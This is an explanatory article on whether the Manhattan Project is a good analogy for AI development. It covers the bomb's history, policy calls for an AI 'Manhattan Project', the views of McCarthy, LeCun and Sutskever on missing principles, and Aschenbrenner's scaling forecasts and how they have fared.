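# The Manhattan Project as a comparison for AI development

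## The bomb programme and how it came to be compared with AI

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it from September 1942 until August 1945, when American aircraft dropped two bombs on Japan. American work on the bomb had started in 1939. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses "Manhattan Project" for the last three years and "the US programme" for the whole effort. The distinction matters because development seems much faster when counted from 1942 than from 1939.

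People who plan or forecast advanced AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project. They usually assume that by 1942 physicists had finished the science, everyone knew what the finished product would be, and only engineering remained. If that is accurate and AI is now in a similar position, a large enough effort might produce advanced AI within a few years. Both conditions can be disputed on details of the physics and the history.

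### The physics in outline

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into smaller pieces and release energy, a process called fission. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered it in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. The idea looks obvious in retrospect, but physicists missed it for four years. Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought it was making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize in 1938 partly for that supposed discovery.

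One split nucleus gives off very little energy, so a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each fission split further nuclei. If each fission causes k others on average, a single fission leads to k^n fissions in the nth round. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Ord puts the necessary growth at more than 20 powers of ten. With k equal to 2, the reaction grows by 20 powers of ten in 67 rounds.

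The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a process that could drive one. The idea became easy to reach once news of fission spread in January 1939, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each reached it independently within about a week.

In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface before hitting a nucleus, so k stays below 1. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) needed to keep a reaction going under given conditions. In early 1939 nobody had a reliable figure for it, so nobody could say whether a bomb was practical.

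Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of the mix. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate the two. Isotope separation has to exploit tiny physical differences, and it took factories on a scale that many scientists at first thought impossible in practice. The Americans funded several methods at once to improve the odds that one would work.

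Plutonium avoided this problem. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction at a steady level. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it. In May 1940, American researchers concluded from theory that such an element should work in a bomb, and Glenn Seaborg's team isolated it early in 1941.

The US programme pursued both materials, which led to two types of bomb. The uranium-235 bomb was comparatively easy to design, but its material was extraordinarily expensive to make. Plutonium was far cheaper to produce but would not work in the simple design, so the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to develop a much harder one, known as implosion. Ord doubts that the laboratory could have finished it in time without three particular experts, including the mathematician John von Neumann.

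### From fission to Hiroshima

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn discovers fission in uranium. |
| August to October 1939 | Albert Einstein and Szilard write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb; the government sets up a Uranium Committee. |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, estimate that the critical mass of uranium-235 is small, and tell the British government in a secret memorandum. |
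| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a uranium bomb is feasible. |
| September 1942 | Groves takes charge of the American effort. |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago starts the first nuclear reactor. |
| July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico sets off a plutonium device, the first nuclear explosion. |
| August 1945 | American aircraft drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima (6 August) and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki (9 August). |

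The whole course took six and a half years. Ord divides it into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment.

In the middle years, the Uranium Committee had little money and was poorly managed. When the British sent over a copy of the MAUD report, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. For two years the Americans had also overlooked a basic point about how a uranium bomb would have to work, until the British told them.

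The US made a major commitment to the bomb in September 1942, when Groves took charge of the project and it received a high priority rating for wartime supplies. The project spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as the US programme had spent in the previous three, and it employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Nobody had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction until three months after Groves took charge. This casts some doubt on the idea that the science was complete when the project began, although physicists had good reasons by then to expect the reactor to work.

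Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan also had wartime programmes. Britain partnered with the Americans, and none of the others had a bomb when the war ended.

### Spending and warning

People have compared AI with the Manhattan Project to call for spending, to warn of danger, and to predict how long AI will take. A speaker may have more than one of these purposes, but each depends on a different similarity. People who call for spending assume that AI matters as much to a country as the bomb did, and those who warn of danger assume that AI could do comparable harm. Only the predictions require the work of developing AI to be similar to that of developing the bomb.

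In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina complained that calls for spending were already "thick on the ground" by 2019. They pointed to one by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in the Washington newspaper The Hill. They also cited Ron Brachman, a former director of cognitive systems work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brachman thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to "create an AI system that has the competence of a three-year old", but his remark included no date.

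In 2020 the Future of Defense Task Force, a congressional group, urged the United States to use the Manhattan Project "as a model" for winning the AI race. Lofgren (2020) quotes the passage in *Some problems with the Future of Defense Task Force report*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) repeated a call from a Politico essay for a similar project devoted to safety rather than to building AI faster.

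The most prominent call came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress had created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 members approved the report, which listed this proposal first among its 32 recommendations, and they counted it among the ten most important.

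AGI means AI at least as capable as people across all or nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ enough that a forecast could be right about the year for one and decades out for another. The Commission's definition starts with systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar than equality. The Foundation for American Innovation described "weak" AGI as a single system able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks.

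The Commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for AI equipment to receive a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that determines which defence orders suppliers must fill first. This clearly resembles the wartime priority given to Groves's project. But the recommendation includes no sum, target date or claim that the technical work resembles the bomb's. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, attributed the proposal to a contest with China that many in both parties wanted to win.

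The executive branch took up the same language in 2025. In February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In March, President Trump invoked the wartime project in a letter to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reprinted in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026). Trump made the comparison formally in an executive order signed on 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", though the mission is a programme for using AI in scientific research. He also described the Manhattan Project as a critical basis for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which may explain why the department's officials favour the comparison.

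Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to a social-media post by the Energy Department, presents the bomb programme as a cautionary tale about science in the service of state power. Gibbons describes other nuclear comparisons. Some people equate the risks of advanced AI with the existential risk from nuclear weapons, and some look to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency for models of control. She criticises much of this but finds the analogy helpful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it.

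In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why scientists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons "eerily similar" to arguments that AI developers give today. He concluded that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is extremely likely to be built if it is feasible. This prediction is about whether people will build it and does not depend on how long the work takes.

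### Using the bomb to predict

The question here is what the making of the bomb implies about when AI milestones will arrive. People have long asked it. Decades ago, John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, estimated the distance to human-level AI in Einsteins and fractions of a Manhattan Project.

A remark about difficulty can easily become a prediction about time. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. Wang grew up in Los Alamos. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that many physicists would consider the discovery of the bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann Hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture in mathematics. A mathematician at the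 AI company Anthropic says he has proved the conjecture with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Wang argued that AI research demands less intellect than such a proof, so AI should soon be able to automate its own research.

Even if the proof stands, the bomb is an odd example to use for this argument. Ord separates the work behind it into "insight", where talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and labour. Scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Someone who solved all the physics in an afternoon would still have had to build the separation plants and wait for them to produce uranium. Wang allowed for something like this when he wrote that AI still lacks know-how and context and faces other practical constraints. A forecaster mainly needs to estimate how long it will take to overcome these limits.

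The bomb programme is useful for prediction mainly if it was a known-scope project. In such a project, people know the goal, the component problems and the underlying science at the start, and only have to fund and do the work. They can then roughly estimate the completion date from the amount of work left and how fast they can do it. Martin and Halina describe building the bomb in nearly these terms, as "complicated, but clear". Without a known scope, the list of tasks is incomplete, so a forecaster who adds up the known tasks will underestimate the total by an unknown amount.

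A forecaster can also look only at how past efforts turned out, without examining how they worked. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it from their record. The base rate is how often, or how fast, those cases succeeded. The choice of class can determine the forecast before the forecaster considers any evidence about AI. The success rate is one out of one if the class contains only the American effort, but one in five if it contains the wartime programmes of all five powers and success means having a bomb of one's own by August 1945.

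The speed of the project depends just as heavily on the starting date chosen. The bomb took three years from Groves's appointment in 1942, six and a half from the discovery of fission in 1938, and about twelve from Szilard's first thought of a chain reaction in 1933. Ord thinks the history is valuable for people working on new technologies, but he advises against treating it as a map and compares it to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land. Anyone who wants to apply one of these figures to AI has to decide which moment in the history of AI corresponds to 1933, 1938 or 1942, and whether AI has reached its equivalent of 1942 at all.

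## The view that the bomb had its science and AI does not

People usually quote John McCarthy as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins" and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, but the figures vary by source. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, and dates the remark to 1978 without giving a source. In his New York Times obituary of McCarthy, Markoff (2011) gave 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources, and dated the remark no more precisely than some years after McCarthy founded Stanford's AI laboratory in 1964. McCarthy may well have told the joke more than once. In both versions he wanted more than one Einstein and less than half a Manhattan Project, so he evidently thought AI lacked ideas more than money.

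He had made the same point seriously in 1972, in notes for the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project on why DARPA should keep funding its work. He declined to give a date for human-level AI because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems. He was sure that the field needed at least one "major stroke of genius". If one was enough, human-level AI might follow within a few years, but it would take far longer if the field needed many discoveries in succession. He therefore estimated five to 500 years.

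McCarthy held this view for the rest of his life. Johnson's *Thinking About Thinking* (1984) quotes him as saying that AI might lack only "one Einstein" but was more likely to be a slow science like genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's experiments to the structure of DNA. In 2007 he told Nilsson, in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, that human-level AI needed new ideas and that nobody can know when someone will have one. According to his Los Angeles Times obituary, *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011), his usual answer was still "five to 500 years".

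### The argument

The reasoning behind the joke has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A crash programme, meaning a rushed effort with very large funds, works when the people running it already know the principles their product depends on.
2. By 1942 physicists knew the principles of the bomb.
3. Nobody yet knows the principles of intelligence.
4. The speed of the bomb programme is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI will arrive.

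The conclusion is only about the bomb's value as evidence. The claim that AI must be a long way off is separate and needs its own support.

Martin and Halina defended all three premises in 2019. They call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. In their account, the project drew on about half a century of earlier work, and its staff had to do very little new nuclear physics. They argue that AI researchers have no comparable body of knowledge, because scientists still lack even a basic understanding of how animals learn and reason flexibly. They conclude that a crash programme is "a much riskier investment" where the principles are unknown or still changing.

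They add that the bomb was a tightly constrained problem. Its builders had to separate enough uranium-235, make enough plutonium and find a way to detonate the plutonium, which would not work in the simple bomb design. General AI has no comparable list of tasks, and people do not agree on what would count as success. Narrow systems, such as one that plays chess, avoid this difficulty, but building them is many separate projects rather than a single one that could be compared with the Manhattan Project.

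Martin and Halina's list of tasks relies partly on hindsight. Nobody in 1942 was planning around the trouble with plutonium, because the project's scientists discovered it later. Martin and Halina are also assessing an investment rather than predicting a date, and a risky investment can succeed early as well as fail completely.

A related argument is that the bomb was mostly engineering. In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos and later recalled the work as mostly engineering and not really science. Feynman's recollection is good evidence because physicists mattered more at Los Alamos than anywhere else in the project. Work at the separation plants would have looked even more like engineering, and Los Alamos received only about 4%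 of the project's money.

Jogalekar says theorists had worked out the essentials of the bomb by the summer of 1942, most notably in a study at Berkeley, California. The biggest obstacle after that was separating uranium isotopes, which the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had thought impossible unless the whole United States became one giant factory. Jogalekar is criticizing the comparison of the Manhattan Project with brain mapping, not AI, but his reasoning also applies to AI. He thinks brain mapping should instead be compared to the small-scale research of the 1930s into atoms and nuclei, because both aim to find out how something works.

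Engineering can also be unpredictable. Jogalekar himself describes implosion as a completely novel technique, in which explosives had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from every side. Until then, people had used explosives only to blow things apart. Feynman's testimony is good evidence that the project was not waiting for a discovery in basic physics, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have listed the remaining work in advance.

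McCarthy's career offers some support for the first premise. In 1956 he organised a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. He told Nilsson that he had heard about Defense Department workshops and thought a lot of smart people could make substantial progress in a summer. He later considered this far too optimistic. The Berkeley theorists worked out the essentials of a bomb in one summer, but they had several years of fission measurements to work from, while the Dartmouth group had almost nothing comparable. The comparison is rough, since the people at Dartmouth came and went and were almost certainly never all there at once.

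### What physicists knew by 1942

Martin and Halina date the discovery of the neutron to 1930, but the British physicist James Chadwick identified it in 1932. Two German physicists had detected the same radiation in 1930 without recognising what it was, which may explain the earlier date. Martin and Halina also count the principles of fission among the achievements of the 1930s, which is only narrowly true, since Hahn discovered fission in December 1938.

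Some of the physics essential to the bomb was newer than "half a century of physics" suggests. When Groves took charge in September 1942, physicists had known about the neutron for ten years and fission for less than four, and Seaborg's team had isolated plutonium only the year before. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that the science was ready by 1942. But the speed of the change matters for forecasting. In late 1938 physicists lacked the central fact on which the bomb depended, and less than four years later they knew enough to justify a huge programme. A field that lacks an essential idea today could also be in a very different position in four years.

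By 1942 physicists were confident about the bomb's basic mechanism. They could explain why a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs a critical mass and knew how to calculate that mass.

Physicists had to get the numbers for that calculation from experiments. They measured how readily each isotope absorbs neutrons, how readily it splits and how many neutrons it releases, because they had no theory of the forces inside the nucleus from which to calculate these values. They had no satisfactory theory of those forces until the 1970s, decades after the Manhattan Project had succeeded without one. Martin and Halina therefore go too far when they write that physicists had worked out the essential principles of how protons and neutrons interact.

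Measurements and a fairly simple model were enough to make good predictions. In the summer of 1942 Fermi's team built test piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a chain reaction, and inferred from them that a bigger pile would sustain one. As they built the full reactor that autumn, they calculated when it would become critical. In Time's *What the Physicist Saw*, a physicist recalls that the answer was the 57th layer of graphite, on the night of 1 December. The reactor ran the next day.

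Much else was still guesswork. Chemists first weighed a plutonium compound in September 1942, and the sample was less than three millionths of a gram. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons plutonium gives off when it splits, so the decision to build factories to produce it rested partly on an assumption that plutonium would behave like uranium-235. Nobody knew which method of isotope separation would work on an industrial scale, and estimates of the critical mass were still rough.

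The second premise is true if "knowing the principles" means being able to calculate whether the bomb should work before building it, but false if it means having a deep understanding of the nucleus. The same standard has to apply to AI. Nobody has a theory of intelligence, but that alone does not put AI researchers in a worse position than the physicists of 1942. They would be in a worse position if they also had no reliable way to predict from measurements what a larger or different system could do. Some of them think that scaling laws provide at least part of such a method. These are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size or to the data or computing power used to train it.

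### The principles that AI is supposed to lack

Yann LeCun, now executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, which trains networks of simple units on large amounts of data. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika, he says that AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before it can reach the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, or go beyond it. He calls this a scientific question and says more scale or engineering will not answer it. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

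One gap LeCun identifies is abstract representation. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting the next word. This is manageable because there are finitely many words, and the model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks a system should first learn a simplified description of a scene that leaves out whatever it cannot predict, and then predict within that description. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking the position of every molecule. His design for this, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), trains the part that simplifies and the part that predicts together.

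LeCun also wants a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model could plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal, even in unfamiliar situations. LeCun says a pure LLM does not do this kind of search. When Manyika points out that some systems generate many answers and select among them, LeCun agrees that this is a form of search, but considers it very primitive. He was still critical of LLMs in September 2026, when the French outlet Alliancy reported him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

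Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a different gap to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said the years from 2012 to 2020 were an age of research, and those from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results by applying the same recipe with more data and computing power. He thought the field was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

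Sutskever thinks the missing principle is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He thinks models do this far worse than people. A model can score very well on difficult tests, yet introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive after a few hours of practice. Sutskever said he had ideas about the cause but would not discuss them in public. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

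LeCun and Sutskever agree that AI lacks a principle but disagree about which one. LeCun wants a different kind of system, while Sutskever is mainly concerned with how systems learn. By 1942, the British and American physicists agreed that a bomb required enough fissile material and a way of bringing it together fast enough. The disagreement in AI is much closer to the situation McCarthy described in 1972, when researchers had not yet identified the main problems. This disagreement is probably the best evidence for the third premise.

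But experts have a poor record of naming the missing principle. McCarthy thought AI needed a formal logic of common sense. Johnson writes that McCarthy hoped for a system of perhaps 100,000 rules or fewer from which a computer could derive everyday facts, such as that a glass will shatter if it falls. In 2007 McCarthy told Nilsson that every so often someone promotes a new idea, which attracts money and then fails to produce human-level intelligence right away. His example was connectionism, the neural network tradition that led to today's models. As late as 2011, the Los Angeles Times said computers could not easily recognise that a string can pull an object but not push it. Chatbots now answer questions about this easily. They learned to do so from text, using neural networks, without anyone first completing McCarthy's logic.

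LeCun had a similar surprise. He spent at least ten years trying to make systems learn about the world by predicting video, and admits in his conversation with Manyika that he did not expect such a simple form of prediction to work so well for text. He may still be right about world models, but his surprise suggests that a forecaster should give more weight to his judgement that something is missing than to his account of what it is, and should allow for the chance that another method will make the missing piece unnecessary.

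### Machines that came before their theory

The best reply to the whole argument is that people have often built working machines before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. John Smeaton later roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design by varying one part at a time and measuring the result, and James Watt improved it much further. Both did this before 1824, when Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of what limits such engines. Physicists established the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists explained how it works.

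If AI is like this, the third premise can be true and advanced AI can still arrive soon, because people could build it without understanding intelligence.

Steam engines did depend on some science, though. Newcomen's engine condensed steam to leave a partial vacuum, and air pressure then pushed the piston down. Experimenters had shown in the seventeenth century that air has weight and can exert great force. Newcomen could manage without a theory of heat, much as the Manhattan Project managed without a theory of nuclear forces, but it is hard to imagine anyone designing his engine without that earlier discovery. The steam engine example is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the inventions that worked before their theory existed and tend to forget the alchemists and builders of perpetual-motion machines, who also had no theory.

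The reply is strongest where builders can learn from partial success. A poor steam engine still pumps some water, so its owner can use it while others improve the design. A bomb with half the necessary uranium produces no nuclear explosion. The Americans had to spend enormous sums on separation plants before they could test a bomb at all, and no government would have done so without a calculation showing that it should work. AI is more like the steam engine. Developers can build a small system, see what it does, sell it and try a larger one, so they need a theory in advance much less than the bomb's builders did.

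Missing principles mainly make dates hard to predict. A forecaster has to add the wait for the necessary ideas to the time it takes to build the system once they exist. The bomb programme after 1942 is evidence mostly about building time. The wait for an idea can be very short or very long. Suppose AI lacks one idea, and researchers have a chance p of finding it each year. The chance of finding it within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, the average wait is 20 years, but there is a 23% chance that someone finds the idea within five years and a 10% chance that nobody has found it after 45.

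The wait depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. If AI needs three ideas, one after another, and each is as hard to find as the one in the first example, the average wait rises to 60 years and the chance of having all three within five years falls to about 0.1%. These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows p, and it should rise as more people work on the problem or as AI systems help with the research. But the figures show why McCarthy's range was so wide, since he did not know whether the field needed one breakthrough or many.

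How long the building will take is also uncertain. LeCun says an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and gives deep learning as an example. The long delay in that case came before researchers had convincing results. He recalls that once the first papers showed deep learning improved speech recognition, nearly every mobile system adopted it within eighteen months.

The argument is little help in predicting dates. Sutskever believes that AI lacks an important principle, and he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then to surpass people, was perhaps five to 20 years away. The lower end of his range is the same as McCarthy's. LeCun expects that "a few" breakthroughs will be needed, which suggests a longer wait unless they come close together. LeCun says many of his colleagues think the field already has the right approach and only needs to scale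 it up, so they would only have to estimate how long the building will take.

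## The view that AI is now mainly an engineering problem

People who think the field only needs to scale up believe that AI researchers already have their equivalent of the chain reaction. In their view, deep learning works and improves with bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. In a note on Altman's essay, also titled *The Intelligence Age*, Lockwood takes the essay as indirect support for using scaling laws to predict when AGI will arrive.

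This view does not require researchers to understand everything. The physicists of 1942 had good reason to expect that a bomb would work, even though they did not understand everything about it. AI developers would be in a similar position if they had equally good reason to think that enough training would produce human-level work. They would still have to find chips, data and electricity, and fix many faults in their models.

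The best evidence for this view is that several problems that seemed to need new ideas did not. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the example of MATH, a set of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of them, and the test's creators thought further progress would probably take new algorithms. Models solved about half by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024. The gains came partly from larger models and partly from other changes, such as getting models to work through problems in steps. These changes were more like Smeaton's improvements to Newcomen's steam engine than the discovery of fission.

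### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He published his 165-page essay that June. In its opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he predicts progress by counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in "effective" computing power, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase. Because the two quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add.

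He compared the increase from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4, which it released in 2023, with the increase he expected by the end of 2027:

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| More efficient algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 |
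| Changes that make models more useful | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Each of the first two sources had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they increased effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, the four years Aschenbrenner mentions would give only four orders of magnitude, but the period from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 is nearly five years, which fits his best guess.

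Aschenbrenner then translated computing power into ability by likening GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. If five orders of magnitude had produced that jump, he reasoned, five more should produce another of similar size and take models past people with doctorates. This is the weakest step in his argument, because scaling laws relate computing power to a model's error, not to its level of schooling. The next five orders of magnitude could therefore produce a much smaller or larger jump in ability than the last five. Aschenbrenner called the comparison with children "highly imperfect" and said GPT-4 was better than most students at some tasks and unable to do others.

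The last row of the table is what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Models in 2024 usually answered at once. He estimated that they could make good use of only a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equated to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions would be like several months of work. He also wanted models to operate a computer and to learn their way around a company as a new employee does. With these changes, he expected something like a remote worker who could take on a project and come back weeks later.

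He defined AGI as AI that could do the work of an AI researcher, and concluded that this was plausible by 2027. His argument didn't depend on robotics, which could take longer. He thought that once AI could do AI research, developers could run millions of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

Aschenbrenner admitted that scaling might fail. Developers were running out of text on the internet, and training on the same text more than about 16 times adds almost nothing. Without "something new", he wrote, progress would level off despite the spending. He thought developers would probably find a way for models to learn by practising, as the Go-playing system AlphaGo had done by playing against itself. So even one of the strongest advocates of scaling thought at least one important research problem remained. He differed from LeCun and Sutskever mainly in thinking that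 well-funded teams would solve it soon.

Aschenbrenner used the Manhattan Project mainly in a later chapter, *The Project*, to predict how the American government would behave. He did not base his date for AGI on how fast the bomb was built. Szilard saw the danger early but officials dismissed it, and Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. Once enough scientists were convinced, the government acted on a huge scale. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027 and a state-led AGI project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He predicted that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

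His main reasons were AI's military importance and the risk that models would be stolen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable to keep well-resourced foreign governments from stealing their models without state help. It also notes that the state has been much less involved in AI than it was in nuclear weapons or space exploration. But *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that governments do not need to control a whole industry to keep their military secrets, and that most military technology has not been developed the way the bomb was.

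### His forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Several people have since checked the essay. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 most of the forecasts he examined about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones were not. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do*, published an assessment in March that the AI model Claude had largely carried out. The forecasts that bear most on this view are these:

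| Forecast | Date he gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models master GPQA, a test of doctorate-level science questions | Within a generation or two of models | True. The best score rose from about 60% in 2024 to 94.3% by May 2026. Experts score about 80% in their own fields. |
| AI outperforms people with doctorates in raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | True on GPQA, but the forecast named no test. |
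| A large technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Behind in March 2026, when Harris put the best figure at $60 billion. |
| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | Around 2026 or 2027 | Early. A congressional commission recommended one in November 2024. |
| A state-led AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not by May 2026. The deadline has not passed. |

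The revenue forecast came from another chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, where Aschenbrenner extended a trend of revenue doubling every six months, a method he called naive. A commenter on Harris's assessment thought that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad. This is a reasonable defence for someone predicting a date, because if revenue doubles every six months, a company at $60 billion is only about four and a half months from $100 billion.

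The same chapter predicted that manufacturers would ship AI chips equivalent to between five and ten million Nvidia H100s in 2024 and tens of millions in 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. This is a total rather than a year's shipments, but it is roughly what the chapter's figures would suggest.

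Aschenbrenner also said that electricity would limit AI more than chips would. Dubach reports that by 2026 buyers were waiting up to six years for large gas turbines, and that manufacturers were sold out through 2027. The shortage supports the view that AI faces an engineering problem, because engineers already know how to build power stations, but it also shows that engineering problems can take years to solve.

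Aschenbrenner's most impressive technical forecast was about giving models more time to think. He gave no precise date, but a few months later OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Someone who agrees with McCarthy could say that researchers needed another idea and found it, while someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner could say that they solved a problem they had expected to solve. For predicting dates, how long the advance took matters more than what people call it. The wait was short, but one case does not show that the next problem will be as easy.

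Leopold Aschenbrenner wrongly expected freely available models to struggle much more to keep up as companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this as his one clear mistake and rates three of his other major forecasts as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. This mistake matters to the comparison with the bomb because anyone can copy a published model, while a government can control access to uranium-235 and plutonium.

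The politics also went differently from Aschenbrenner's prediction. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but no laboratories merged and Congress did not provide trillions. The administration loosened controls on exporting AI chips, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. Aschenbrenner did write that the project might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so a generous judge could count contracts such as Anthropic's $200 million defence contract as its start. But such contracts give the government far less power over factories, scientists and materials than Groves had.

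These results are better evidence about Aschenbrenner's inputs than about his conclusion. He predicted chips, power and test scores well, and all of them had trends he could extend. His main forecast, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027, is not yet due. It also depends on how computing power translates into ability, which has no comparable trend line.

### OpenAI's schedule

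Altman wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025) that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI can confidently build AGI* also quotes him as saying he missed the days of AI research "back when we didn't know how". If he meant these remarks literally, OpenAI had moved from looking for a method to applying one.

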